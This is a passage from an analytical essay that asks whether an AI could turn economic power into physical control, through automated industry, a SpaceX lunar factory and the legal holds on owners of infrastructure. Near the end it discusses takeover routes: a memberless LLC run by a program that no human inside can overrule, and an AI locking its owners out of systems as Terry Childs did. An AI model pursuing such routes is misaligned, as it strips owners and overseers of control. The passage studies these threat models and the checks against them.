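Binder finds that a fully automated American economy could double its physical output about once a year. With construction delays, doubling would still take well under two years, or about 20 months if people consumed half the output. Growth would start more slowly because the necessary factories don't exist yet. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

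Binder also estimates that a $30,000 robot working day and night could replace someone who costs $30 an hour and pay for itself in six weeks. That assumes the robot works as fast as a person, never stops and costs nothing to power or repair. If it replaced only 30 hours of human work a week, it would pay for itself in 33 weeks. Even a payback time of six weeks wouldn't let the economy double in six weeks, because the mines, power stations and factories that robots depend on would have to grow too.

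The argument depends heavily on the assumption that an AI capable of every remote job could also control a robot. Binder points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that surgeons operate with them. Machines can already do skilled physical work when a skilled person controls them, which is good evidence that a lack of suitable hardware isn't the main obstacle. But we can't infer from this how soon AI will be able to control them in an untidy workshop.

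### Mines, energy, chips and gearboxes

Critics of this argument often point to raw materials. Binder argues that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would hardly slow growth. This addresses the cost of materials better than the time needed to supply them. A new mine often takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production, partly because of permits and exploration, and an economy that doubles every year would need twice as much metal long before then. Existing mines could expand sooner, and robots might speed up digging, but Binder's main calculation doesn't include the poorer ore that miners turn to as the best runs out.

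Energy is a larger constraint. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. If people also refused to burn coal and gas to protect the climate, he thinks the economy would take closer to two years than one to double. Even that is much faster than utilities have ever expanded a large grid. A robot economy would also need power stations and permits, as Meta did in Louisiana.

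Binder calculates that chips and robots would account for so little of total output that even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely affect growth. But a shortage of even a cheap input can stop production. Suppose each machine in the simple economy needs one special gearbox, and the supply of gearboxes can grow by only 20% a year. The number of machines can't grow faster than that for long, so it takes almost four years to double, even if gearboxes are a tiny share of the cost. Growth speeds up again if the machines can build more gearbox factories, but it may not if making a gearbox requires knowledge that only a few firms have.

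A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. It relies on thousands of suppliers, many of which make parts that few others can. A government table records what such a part costs, but not how to make it. A very capable AI might work this out faster than people did, but it would still need to build and test the equipment.

Gearboxes are also a problem for robots. Denain and Rivière find that the parts closest to limiting production are *reducers*, precise gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Manufacturers make about 3 million a year of the type that humanoids need for their heaviest joints. A typical humanoid uses six, so the entire supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. Reducers are far easier to make than chips, and Denain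 and Rivière expect suppliers to expand.

Denain and Rivière also imagine that robots suddenly become good enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. They think companies could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year three years later, and plausibly 5–10 million. The factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually at least two years in Western countries. *AI 2027* describes production of a million robots a month, or twelve million a year, which is above Denain and Rivière's plausible range and two years sooner. The figures differ partly because Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers instead of a superintelligence. They also leave out robots that help to build robots, because capable ones would first have to exist in large numbers.

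Building these first robots would take a lot of people. Denain and Rivière estimate that producing ten million humanoids a year would require about 40,000 construction workers to build the plants, then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. That is a tiny share of the world's workforce, though it doesn't include the suppliers' workers.

One reader of the forum version of *The industrial explosion* suggests avoiding these supply chains by growing robots from living tissue. Fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days, so the reader imagines breeding them in huge numbers and turning them into large, useful creatures. Nobody knows how to do this, but the reader is right that living things, unlike factories, can reproduce without parts such as gearboxes from Japan.

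Some jobs may remain impossible to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. If output doubled every year, that would take a little over four years. The argument works if the freed workers can learn the remaining task in time, but training enough former shop assistants to repair ASML's machines, for example, could take longer than that.

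### From 5 million to 3.6 billion

About 3.6 billion people have jobs, while there were roughly 4.7 million robots in 2024. The number of robots would have to double about 9.6 times to match the number of workers. The time required depends almost entirely on how long each doubling takes.

| Assumption | Time to double | Years to reach 3.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's fully automated economy | 1 year | 9.5 |
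| The same, with half of output going to people | 20 months | 16 |
| The same as the first, without fossil fuels | About 2 years | 19 |
| The number of industrial robots keeps growing 9% a year | 8 years | 76 |

The estimates in the first three rows begin only once the whole economy is automated, so they exclude the years needed to reach that point. The last row describes machines that people buy for particular jobs, one factory at a time. IFR doesn't expect a sudden change soon and forecasts that yearly installations will rise to 806,000 in 2029.

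Yearly production of humanoid robots would pass 3.6 billion sooner, in about nine years, if it kept doubling every six months from 16,000. That would take almost 18 doublings in a row, and Denain and Rivière already expect the pace to slow.

Robot counts also don't show how many workers the robots could replace. IFR uses an international standard that defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable arm or similar device that can move in at least three directions. Such a machine might weld as much as three people but be unable to open a door. If each robot did the work of three people, the world would need only 1.2 billion of them, and at 9% growth it would get there about 13 years sooner than if each did the work of one. If each did a tenth of a person's work, it would take 27 years longer. A worker can also switch from making deliveries to fixing a leak on the same day, while a welding arm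 has to be reprogrammed before it can do a new task.

An AI that wanted to do without people would need enough robots to do every job in the chain that keeps its own machines running, from mines to chip factories. That wouldn't take billions, because many of the world's 3.6 billion workers teach, nurse, sell insurance or cut hair, and a system of factories could do without most of that work. Nobody has worked out how many robots it would take, and the variety of jobs may matter more than the number of robots.

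### Signs that people are no longer needed

The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to assemble its industrial robot arms for more than 20 years. Its plant has reportedly run for up to 30 days at a time with no one inside. But people still come in to maintain the machines, and other companies supply the parts. A better test of full automation would be whether the plant and its main suppliers could run for a year without anyone entering them, even when something broke.

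Repairs would be an especially good test because each one is a little different. Independent testers could send a robot to fix a failed pump in a factory it had never seen, without instructions written for that repair, and compare it with an experienced technician. If robots fixed such faults about as often and as quickly as technicians over hundreds of visits, it would be much harder to argue that people are still needed for their hands-on skill.

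For businesses run by agents, the equivalent would be a shop that made a profit for a year after paying for its rent, staff and AI, without anyone at Andon Labs stepping in. It would also have to do at least as well as a similar shop with a human manager. That would show that agents can manage people, though the shop would still need people for physical work such as unpacking boxes.

Strikes at highly automated plants would be natural experiments in whether the plants still need human workers. If production fell within days of the technicians stopping work, the plant still needed them. If it continued for six months, the plant probably didn't, unless managers had done the repairs. Economists could also add up the hours of human work behind each new robot, including work at mines, power stations and parts makers, because a fall at the robot factory alone might only mean that the work had moved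 to a supplier.

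## A factory on the moon as a test case

Critics cite factories on the moon as the most obvious leap in the argument, though for Bostrom's paperclip machine they would have been a small early step. In 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, told investors that it intends to make satellites on the moon out of lunar soil. People direct the project, and most of SpaceX's revenue comes from internet subscriptions, so it doesn't test whether an AI could get to the moon through advertising. But it does show how far a company with plenty of money and persuasive power can go.

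### What SpaceX plans to build

SpaceX's share prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes lunar factories that would make millions of satellites carrying solar-powered AI chips. *‘Pure insanity’* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX wants to extract aluminium, titanium and silicon from lunar soil and ship chips and some other materials from Earth. *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* (Wall, 2026) says the factories would make the satellites' solar panels and the radiators that get rid of their heat, with robots doing much of the work. A *mass driver*, a long track that accelerates objects with electromagnets, would then launch the finished satellites into space without rockets.

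SpaceX calculates that launching 100 gigawatts of AI computing from Earth each year would mean putting about a million tonnes into orbit. Launching from the moon takes about a twentieth of the energy, and a mass driver works well there because there is no air to slow the satellites.

In Musk's most ambitious version, which he described in February, lunar factories could put 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space every year, according to The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania*. SpaceX is aiming for about 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne of satellite, so even 500 terawatts would weigh five billion tonnes, more than twice as much as all the steel the world makes in a year. Even a much smaller factory, making 100,000 tonnes of satellites a year, would add ten gigawatts of capacity a year, twice the planned capacity of Meta's site in Louisiana.

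### What exists so far

SpaceX's current rockets work well. In 2025 they put 2,213 tonnes into orbit, and SpaceX has reused one booster 34 times. But the moon plan depends on Starship, a much larger rocket designed to carry 100 tonnes to orbit and be fully reusable. SpaceX has invested more than $15 billion in Starship and was preparing for its 14th test flight in August 2026.

A Starship also has to refuel in orbit before it can take a heavy load to the moon. SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) reported in February that SpaceX had repeatedly delayed demonstrating this, and in June SpaceX still listed refuelling among its technical difficulties. No Starship has landed on the moon, and nobody has built a mine or a factory there. The American company Firefly Aerospace landed about 100 kilograms of instruments on the moon in March 2025, a thousandth of what SpaceX wants a Starship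 to carry.

Money is less of a problem. SpaceX hoped to raise up to $75 billion in its public share sale, according to Moneywise's *SpaceX's IPO filing has a whopping 38 pages of risk factors*. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the sale valued the company at a record $1.77 trillion. NASA is paying for some of the groundwork because it wants a permanent base for astronauts. In November it chose eight companies, including SpaceX, to compete for up to $10 billion of lunar deliveries over the next decade. It plans to set up power, cargo transport and communications between 2029 and 2032, and to make the base livable after that. A large factory would first need all of this on a much bigger scale.

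SpaceX has warned investors that its plans for the moon rely on unproven technology and may never be commercially viable. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) notes that the law requires such warnings and that they help protect companies from lawsuits. The warning is therefore weak evidence that SpaceX privately expects to fail.

### What engineers think of it

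Jim Cantrell, SpaceX's first vice president of business development, told Gerut that the plan was "pure insanity" but very feasible, because the moon has the minerals. He isn't sure he will live to see it. He thinks the factories would need nuclear power, because night on the moon lasts 14 days.

Jaret Matthews, who left SpaceX in 2019 to build lunar rovers, says moon dust is sharp and electrically charged, so it wears down machinery and clings to solar panels. One part of a machine can be hotter than boiling water while another is at about −185°C. He expects lunar factories to be fully robotic because keeping human workers there would be too expensive and dangerous.

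Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer who has campaigned for decades to send people to Mars, thinks the moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city. He also doubts that data centres in space can compete with those on Earth. These engineers all have some stake in the question, since Matthews sells moon rovers and Zubrin wants Musk to go to Mars instead. Their descriptions of particular obstacles are therefore more useful than their overall verdicts.

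David's *Elon Musk wants to put a satellite catapult on the moon* traces the mass driver to the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who proposed it in 1974 for throwing baseball-sized lumps of lunar ore into space. Laboratory prototypes suggested that a 160-metre track would be enough.

Satellites would need a much longer track. An object has to reach about 2,380 metres per second to escape the moon. If it accelerates steadily at *a* along a track of length *L*, its final speed *v* is given by *v*² = 2*aL*. On a 160-metre track, *a* has to be about 1,800 times Earth's gravity, which ore can survive but folded solar panels probably can't. Limiting the acceleration to six times Earth's gravity, roughly the most a rocket's cargo has to withstand, would take a track about 48 kilometres long.

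General Atomics made the electromagnetic aircraft launcher on one of the US Navy's carriers. The company's Robert Peterkin wants the government to pay for adapting it to the moon, which would presumably benefit General Atomics. The navy's launcher shows that the basic technology works, but it releases aircraft at about 70 metres per second, and a lunar version would have to be around 35 times as fast.

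### Musk's dates

When Musk described the factory to xAI employees in February 2026, he did not explain how SpaceX could build it, according to *Elon Musk wants to build an AI satellite factory on the moon* (Conger and Mac, 2026). He has also given no schedule for it, although he said a city on the moon might be possible in less than ten years.

His earlier dates have been far too optimistic. In 2016 he said SpaceX would send cargo to Mars by 2018. He later planned to send five Starships there in 2026 and people in 2028, but by February 2026 he expected the first flights to be five to seven years away. When NASA hired SpaceX in 2021 to land astronauts on the moon, the goal was 2024. Leaked documents that Scientific American described in June 2026 suggest SpaceX is now aiming for September 2028.

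Ryan Westerdahl, a former SpaceX engineer, says Musk is usually off by a few years. That fits Musk's record with rockets, since SpaceX eventually made reusable boosters routine after many people doubted it could. But SpaceX was improving existing machines, and nobody has run a factory on the moon, so his past delays may be a poor guide to this one.

### How much a moon factory would import

*Closure* is the share of a factory's inputs, by mass, that the factory can make on site. Suppose a plant on the moon makes 100,000 tonnes of satellites a year from the same mass of inputs, with 95% closure. It would still have to import 5,000 tonnes a year from Earth. tportal's *Musk želi izgraditi divovski katapult na Mjesecu* puts Starship's cargo capacity to the moon at up to 100 tonnes, which SpaceX has yet to demonstrate. At that capacity, the plant would need 50 landings a year, almost one a week.

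Each landing also requires several more launches to carry fuel. In 2021 Musk estimated that filling a lunar Starship's 1,200-tonne tanks would take at most eight flights, and that half-full tanks might be enough. He assumed each flight would bring 150 tonnes. The current version is designed to carry 100 tonnes, so filling the tanks would take 12 flights even if no fuel boiled away in orbit. A NASA official said in 2023 that one landing would take launches "in the high teens".

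The table assumes 12 refuelling flights, so each landing takes 13 launches.

| Closure | Imports per year | Landings per year | Launches per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 tonnes | 100 | 1,300 |
| 95% | 5,000 tonnes | 50 | 650 |
| 99% | 1,000 tonnes | 10 | 130 |
| 99.9% | 100 tonnes | 1 | 13 |

At 95% closure, the factory would need about as many launches each year as SpaceX had made to orbit in total by March 2026. That doesn't include the launches needed to deliver the factory itself.

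The 650 launches would carry 65,000 tonnes to orbit a year, still much less than the million tonnes a year that Musk says SpaceX is working towards. SpaceX also wants to cut the cost of reaching orbit by 99% from its historical average of $18,500 per kilogram. At $185 per kilogram, the launches would cost about $12 billion a year. At $2,700, NASA's figure for an early version of the Falcon 9, they would cost about $176 billion. The cash Meta's business brings in could cover $12 billion a year, but not $176 billion.

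Musk's 500 terawatts would need far more than 95% closure. Suppose SpaceX reached his eventual goal of putting ten million tonnes a year into orbit, all of it to supply the moon. With 13 launches per landing, about 770,000 tonnes would arrive. Today's AI chips use roughly a kilowatt each, so 500 terawatts would power 500 billion of them. That leaves about 1.5 grams per chip for everything shipped from Earth. Making the rest of the satellite lighter wouldn't help, so the factories would almost certainly have to make chips too.

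### Why the last few percent are the hardest

Lunar soil consists mostly of oxygen and silicon, with useful amounts of aluminium, iron, calcium, magnesium and titanium. A factory could use these for the heavy, simple parts of a satellite, such as its frame, radiators and the glass over its solar cells, so high closure by mass is plausible. But the soil contains very little carbon or nitrogen, which manufacturers need for most plastics, lubricants and circuit boards.

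Chips are much harder to make. A chip plant needs extremely pure chemicals and hundreds of carefully controlled steps. ASML's newest printing machine for advanced chips weighs about 150 tonnes, so delivering one would take more than one Starship. Its mirrors, lasers and sensors would eventually need replacing, and making them on the moon would require still more specialised machines, so eliminating one import can create others.

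A company has little reason to make chips on the moon while they remain light and easy to ship. The factory would therefore make nearly all of its satellites' mass but couldn't finish a satellite without a delivery from Earth. A shortage of spare bearings for its robots could also hold up production, just as a shortage of gearboxes could on Earth.

### Two designs for a factory that grows

SpaceX could try sending a small factory that makes more machines, instead of shipping a huge one. University researchers and NASA engineers designed such a factory during a ten-week study of space automation in the summer of 1980. Their report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describes a 100-tonne "seed" that robots would set up on the moon. Some machines would dig up soil and separate it into useful materials, while others would turn these into parts and assemble them. The researchers thought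 the seed could make a copy of itself in a year.

The lunar factory was expected to reach 90% to 96% closure, with electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments coming from Earth. Engineers call such imports *vitamins*, because a factory needs only small amounts of them but can't do without them.

If every factory copied itself once a year, one seed would become 1,024 factories in ten years, with a total mass of about 100,000 tonnes. But their imports would grow just as fast unless closure kept improving. Without that improvement, the last doubling would add 51,200 tonnes of machinery and need 2,000 to 5,100 tonnes of vitamins, or 20 to 51 Starship landings in one year.

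*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello, Mueller and Mantovani, 2013) proposes starting a lunar industry with crude machines that can't copy themselves. People on Earth control the machines remotely at first, and each generation helps make a more capable one. Electronics come from Earth until the later generations, when the industry can make nearly everything it needs and run itself.

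In Metzger and colleagues' model, 12 tonnes of equipment delivered over about 20 years grows into 156 tonnes of machinery, including 60 humanoid robots. With faster manufacturing and 41 tonnes delivered, the result is 40,000 tonnes of machinery and 100,000 robots. This growth is equivalent to doubling about every five years in the first case and every two in the second, compared with every year in NASA's design. The outcome depends heavily on the assumed speed of manufacturing, which nobody has measured on the moon. They describe their modelling as simple and say it needs further analysis.

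One Starship could carry all 41 tonnes with room to spare, so if Metzger and colleagues are right, rockets would hardly limit growth. Building the machines on board would be more difficult.

### From a laboratory to a factory

Researchers have made some progress on those machines. In 2020, a team from the University of Glasgow, the European Space Agency and the British company Metalysis extracted 96% of the oxygen from simulated lunar soil by heating it in molten salt and running a current through it. The process left behind a mixture of metal alloys. In 2023, NASA used a powerful laser to extract oxygen from simulated soil in a vacuum chamber.

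The rocket company Blue Origin announced in 2023 that it had made solar cells from simulated moon soil. It melted the soil and used electricity to separate out iron, aluminium and silicon, then purified the silicon to more than 99.999%. In 2025, a team led by University of Potsdam researchers made solar cells on glass melted from simulated moon soil, but the layer that absorbs light used ingredients from Earth.

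These experiments are good evidence that the chemistry works, but they used small amounts of carefully prepared material, with people nearby to fix any problems. Nobody has announced making metal, oxygen or solar cells from lunar soil on the moon itself. A factory there would have to dig up and process thousands of times as much soil, of varying composition, through repeated two-week nights. A small unattended plant that made metal on the moon for a year would be much stronger evidence that such a factory is possible. The evidence would be stronger still if the plant used the metal to replace one of its own worn parts.

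### What persuasion and money supplied

Musk has persuaded investors to support a plan that he says "sounds totally nuts". Greg Martin of Rainmaker Securities told Gerut that the plan felt very speculative, but that Musk had earned investors' trust by making them so much money. An AI with no such record would find it harder to get people to invest in a moon factory, even if it made a better argument.

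Musk was less successful at changing the government's priorities. SpacePolicyOnline credits him with convincing Donald Trump to promise a Mars landing in his 2025 inaugural address, but within a year the White House was concentrating on reaching the moon before China. SpaceX then turned towards the moon too. Regulators have also kept some of their power. After a failure on Starship's 12th test flight, SpaceX had to investigate and satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration that the failure didn't endanger the public before it could fly again. A persuasive company might get a faster decision from regulators, but it would still have to fix the rocket.

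Advertising contributed very little of the money. SpaceX's social network, X, sells advertisements, but the division that includes X and the company's AI business brought in only $3.2 billion of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025 and lost $6.4 billion. The satellite internet service, Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, which did not cover the losses elsewhere. The launch business alone lost $542 million in the company's first quarter after going public, according to Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*. SpaceX therefore depends on investors and lenders to pay for much of what it builds.

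SpaceX can use that money to hire engineers and buy steel, but it can't buy as many AI chips as it wants. It hopes to build a giant chip plant called Terafab with Tesla and Intel, but either company could leave the project.

No mining robot has survived for years in lunar dust, so an AI can't obtain a proven one through persuasion or money. It could fund many attempts to build one that lasts that long, which would help a lot, but the attempts may still fail. The same is true of refuelling a Starship in orbit and of raising closure.

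A lunar factory's distance from any police force could help its owner keep control of it, but the owner would still depend on people on Earth. If someone stopped the chip shipments, the factory would have to stop making satellites once its stock of chips ran out.

### What a superintelligence could speed up

A superintelligence could probably design the mass driver and the factory much faster than people can. It might also find satellite designs that need fewer imported parts; raising closure from 95% to 99% would save 520 launches a year in the example above. It could also run the robots from a computer on the moon, whereas people controlling them from Earth would wait more than two and a half seconds to see the result of each command.

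The AI couldn't shorten the lunar night. Suppose engineers want to test whether a new mining robot survives a full lunar day and night, and then improve the design. Musk says rockets can leave for the moon every ten days and arrive in two, and a lunar day and night together last about 29 days. Including the wait for the next launch, each round takes about six weeks, even if building the next robot takes no time. Forty rounds would take about four and a half years.

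As with the F-35, testing several versions at once would save time. Vacuum chambers on Earth can imitate the moon's cold and dust, so the superintelligence could catch many faults before launch. But chambers can't reproduce the moon's weak gravity for long, and some faults appear only after years of wear. The superintelligence would also have to wait for Starship, whose first 12 test flights took three years, to become reliable.

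Even if a superintelligence designed a flawless version of NASA's 100-tonne seed today and SpaceX landed it tomorrow, the factories would need ten years of annual doubling to reach 100,000 tonnes. A better design might double every six months, which would cut the wait to five years if deliveries of vitamins (parts the factories can't make themselves) from Earth kept up.

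## The difference between owning infrastructure and controlling it

Suppose the drinks company now owns its bottling plants, a chemical works and two data centres, all paid for. Other people can still stop it from using them, through the law, by force, or by refusing to run or supply them.

### Three holds on a rich owner

Ownership depends on the law. The company owns the chemical works because courts will remove anyone else who tries to run it, but a court can also rule against the company. Regulators can suspend its licence to handle chemicals, or stop issuing permits, as the governor of Texas did with grid connections. Governments can also freeze property. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments froze the houses, yachts and bank accounts of many Russian billionaires, who remained the legal owners but could no longer sell them.

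Court orders matter because somebody will enforce them. A company could hire armed guards to resist, but guards need pay and ammunition. The Russian mercenary company Wagner relied on the Russian state for much of its money and weaponry. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had tens of thousands of fighters when he sent some of them towards Moscow in June 2023. He called them back within about a day, and two months later he died in a plane crash.

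The people who run and supply an asset also have some control over it, which they can use even against a government. In 1951 Iran nationalised the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, including its refinery at Abadan, then the largest in the world. The British technicians left, and Britain and the big oil companies kept most tankers and buyers away. Iran had the refinery, legal authority over it and an army, but it exported very little oil for more than two years. If only an AI could run a plant, a government that seized the plant could end up in the same position.

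| Hold | Who has it | How fast it can work | How an owner might weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Courts, regulators, governments | Days to freeze an account, years for a competition case | Appeal, lobby, move assets abroad |
| Force | Police and armies | Hours, once someone gives the order | Hire guards, win over a government |
| Operation and supply | Staff, utilities, banks, parts makers | Minutes for electricity, months for spare parts | Automate, stockpile, buy the suppliers |

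### A company with its own army

The British East India Company went further than any other business in turning money into physical control. Elizabeth I gave it a charter in 1600 to trade with Asia. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 of its soldiers under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal, who had perhaps 50,000 men. Clive had made a secret deal with one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept much of the army out of the fighting. Powerful Bengali bankers also supported the plot. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more territory, and by the early nineteenth century the company had an army of nearly 200,000.

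The British state took away the East India Company's powers in stages. In 1772, after a severe famine in Bengal and a financial crisis in Europe, the company ran short of cash and asked the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the following year and began to regulate how it ruled. In 1784 a government board took charge of its political decisions. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833. In 1857 much of the company's Bengal army rebelled, and the company lost operational control of those troops while it still legally ruled India. After a brutal war, Parliament transferred the company's territories and soldiers to the Crown.

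Historians disagree about what kind of organisation the East India Company was. William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019) describes it as a profit-seeking corporation that conquered much of India with little supervision. Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that it had acted as a government since the seventeenth century, running courts and raising taxes in its settlements. If Stern is right, it is a weaker precedent for the drinks company, because it began with powers of government that no ordinary business has. Either way, those powers came from a charter that the state could change.

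### Borrowing a government's soldiers

By the early 1950s United Fruit, an American banana company, was the largest private landowner in Guatemala and controlled the country's main railway, but it had no army. In 1952 President Jacobo Árbenz began to redistribute uncultivated land from large estates, and over the next two years his government took nearly 400,000 acres from United Fruit. The government offered compensation based on the low values the company had declared for tax.

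United Fruit's publicist was Edward Bernays, who had argued in his 1928 book *Propaganda* that experts could and should shape public opinion. He took American journalists to Guatemala at the company's expense and supplied newspapers and politicians with material that portrayed the government as a communist foothold. In August 1953 President Eisenhower approved a CIA operation against Árbenz. In June 1954 a few hundred exiles crossed the border while a CIA radio station broadcast false reports of a much larger rebel force. Guatemalan officers, who feared that American troops would come next, refused to defend the president, and he resigned on 27 June. The new government returned United Fruit's land.

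Accounts still differ on how much Bernays contributed. *Bitter Fruit* (1982), by Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer, treats the company's campaign and connections as central. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, and his brother Allen, who ran the CIA, had both worked for a law firm that represented United Fruit's interests. Richard Immerman's *The CIA in Guatemala* (1982) gives more weight to the Cold War beliefs of American officials. Piero Gleijeses's *Shattered Hope* (1991) goes further, concluding that Árbenz really was close to Guatemala's communists and that this worried Washington far more than the company's land did. José Manuel Fortuny, who had led the communist party, told Gleijeses that the United States would have overthrown the government even if Guatemala had grown no bananas.

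The company's treatment afterwards fits Gleijeses's account better. Within a week of the resignation, the Eisenhower administration sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade, and in 1958 the company agreed to create a competitor out of its own assets and sell its stake in the railway. An administration that had acted mainly to serve United Fruit would hardly have sued it. The campaign may still have made the coup easier to justify to Americans, but Bernays was addressing people who already feared communism. Similarly, the AI in the petition experiments got most of its signatures from people who already agreed. American help in Guatemala also didn't give United Fruit control of its workers in Honduras, who went on strike in May 1954 and stopped its business there for about two months.

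### What the courts took from Google, and what they left

The American government sued Google over its search business in 2020 and over its advertising technology in 2023, and won both cases. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* sets out the rulings. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had used exclusive distribution contracts to keep its monopolies in search and in the text advertisements that accompany results. In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied together two products that websites use to sell advertising space: an ad server, which chooses the advertisement a visitor sees, and AdX, an exchange where advertisers bid for the space.

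| | Search | Advertising technology |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling against Google | August 2024 | April 2025 |
| Remedies decision | September 2025 | September 2026 |
| What Google must do | Give up exclusive contracts, share some search data and results with rivals | End the tie, send AdX bids to rival ad servers, accept a monitor for six years |
| What the government wanted but didn't get | A sale of the Chrome browser, and possibly of the Android operating system | A sale of AdX, and half of the net revenue from both products held in a fund |
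| Stage in autumn 2026 | Both sides are appealing | The parties are working out the final judgment, and Google plans to appeal |

Brinkema refused to order a sale partly because the government hadn't shown a close enough link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. Google had also gained its position through lawful investment and by attracting advertisers with its search engine. But she had practical reasons too. National Law Review reports that AdX is entangled with Google systems containing more than 100 million lines of code, that comparable moves have taken five to eight years, and that the government never found a viable buyer. Google could carry out the changes she ordered within 15 months. So the difficulty of running AdX without Google helped Google keep it, much as the technicians' departure from Abadan had weakened Iran.

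Google did lose some control. The monitor will have access to its documents, employees and source code. National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case* points out that the remedy regulates how Google uses its assets without changing who owns them. AdX keeps 20% of each sale, and an expert for the government estimated that one of the changes alone would reduce this to roughly 16.6%, about what rivals charge.

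People disagree about whether this is enough. The Department of Justice (2026) called the decision a significant victory. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges found that Google had broken the law and then let it keep its competitive weapons. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in court. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, reports that the European Commission thinks Google can fix the same conduct only by selling part of its services.

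The law has also been slow. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026, six years after the lawsuit against Google began, the judge was worried that the search remedies still weren't ready. Google and the government had asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google can still pay to be the default search engine, and several states want the court to ban those payments. *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* (Dreid, 2026) quotes their argument that Google could otherwise buy future defaults with the proceeds of past illegal conduct. In advertising technology, Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reported in mid-November that the exact obligations were still unsettled.

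Meanwhile, Alphabet has greatly increased its spending on data centres, and neither ruling limits that. American competition law forbids certain ways of winning or keeping a monopoly, but not size itself. If the drinks company's AI won its market only by writing better advertisements, a court would have little reason under this law to intervene, however many factories the company then built.

### Whether an AI can own anything

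Unlike Google, software can't own things, because it is not a legal person, meaning something that can hold property, sign contracts and sue. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) cites a standard summary of American law that treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The drinks company's AI may decide how to spend a billion dollars a year, but the money belongs to the company.

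Bayern, a law professor, thinks there is a way around this. He first proposed it in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014), and it relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of American business whose owners are called members. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019), he describes four steps:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
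2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program and its equipment to the company.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

The program still isn't a legal person, but the company is, and no human inside it can overrule the program.

The lawyer Matt Scherer objects that courts wouldn't allow the last step. He argues that some laws define an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons, so a company without members would stop being an LLC. Bayern replies that a definition doesn't override the more specific rules in the same law, and that New York's law explicitly provides for companies that temporarily have no members. A model law used by several states dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members, but Bayern treats this as a default that the founder can change.

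If courts disagreed with him, the founder could set up two companies that own each other, so that each has a member. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers to become members and require 990 of them to approve any change. If 20 of them have already agreed to vote against every change, the other 980 are too few to approve one.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that this would work and finds it alarming. He expects companies run by algorithms to do best in crime, because nobody can imprison a program. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can escape strict rules by moving its registration elsewhere. The risk is serious for money and data but smaller for a chemical works, which can't move and which inspectors can find.

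Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned AI personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. A bill introduced in the Missouri Senate would also stop AI systems from managing companies or controlling property. A ban on personhood alone might not affect Bayern's method, because the company is the legal person. Bayern also argues that one permissive state would be enough, since states generally accept each other's rules on how a company governs itself. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises such laws as premature and too categorical.

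Even if Bayern is right, his method only gives software a way to own property. Regulators could still fine the company or ask a court to dissolve it. Bayern notes that the software would need to know when to hire a lawyer, or it could lose lawsuits by default. It would also have to find a bank and suppliers willing to deal with it. A human founder would first have to want, or be persuaded, to set the software free.

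### When the owner objects

An AI whose owner is happy with it doesn't need any of this. Suppose the drinks company's shareholders are delighted with their AI and leave every decision to it. If a competitor tries to occupy the chemical works, the police will remove it, which in practice protects the AI's control. Only outsiders could then use the three holds against the AI, and they would need a reason to do so.

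If the company that owns the infrastructure objects, it can tell its bank to ignore the AI's instructions, ask a court for an order and send engineers to disconnect the AI, all at the same time. The AI might respond by locking everyone else out, as Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, did in July 2008. He refused to give his managers the passwords to the city's computer network. The network kept running, but nobody else could administer it. The police arrested him, and after about a week in jail he gave the passwords to the mayor.

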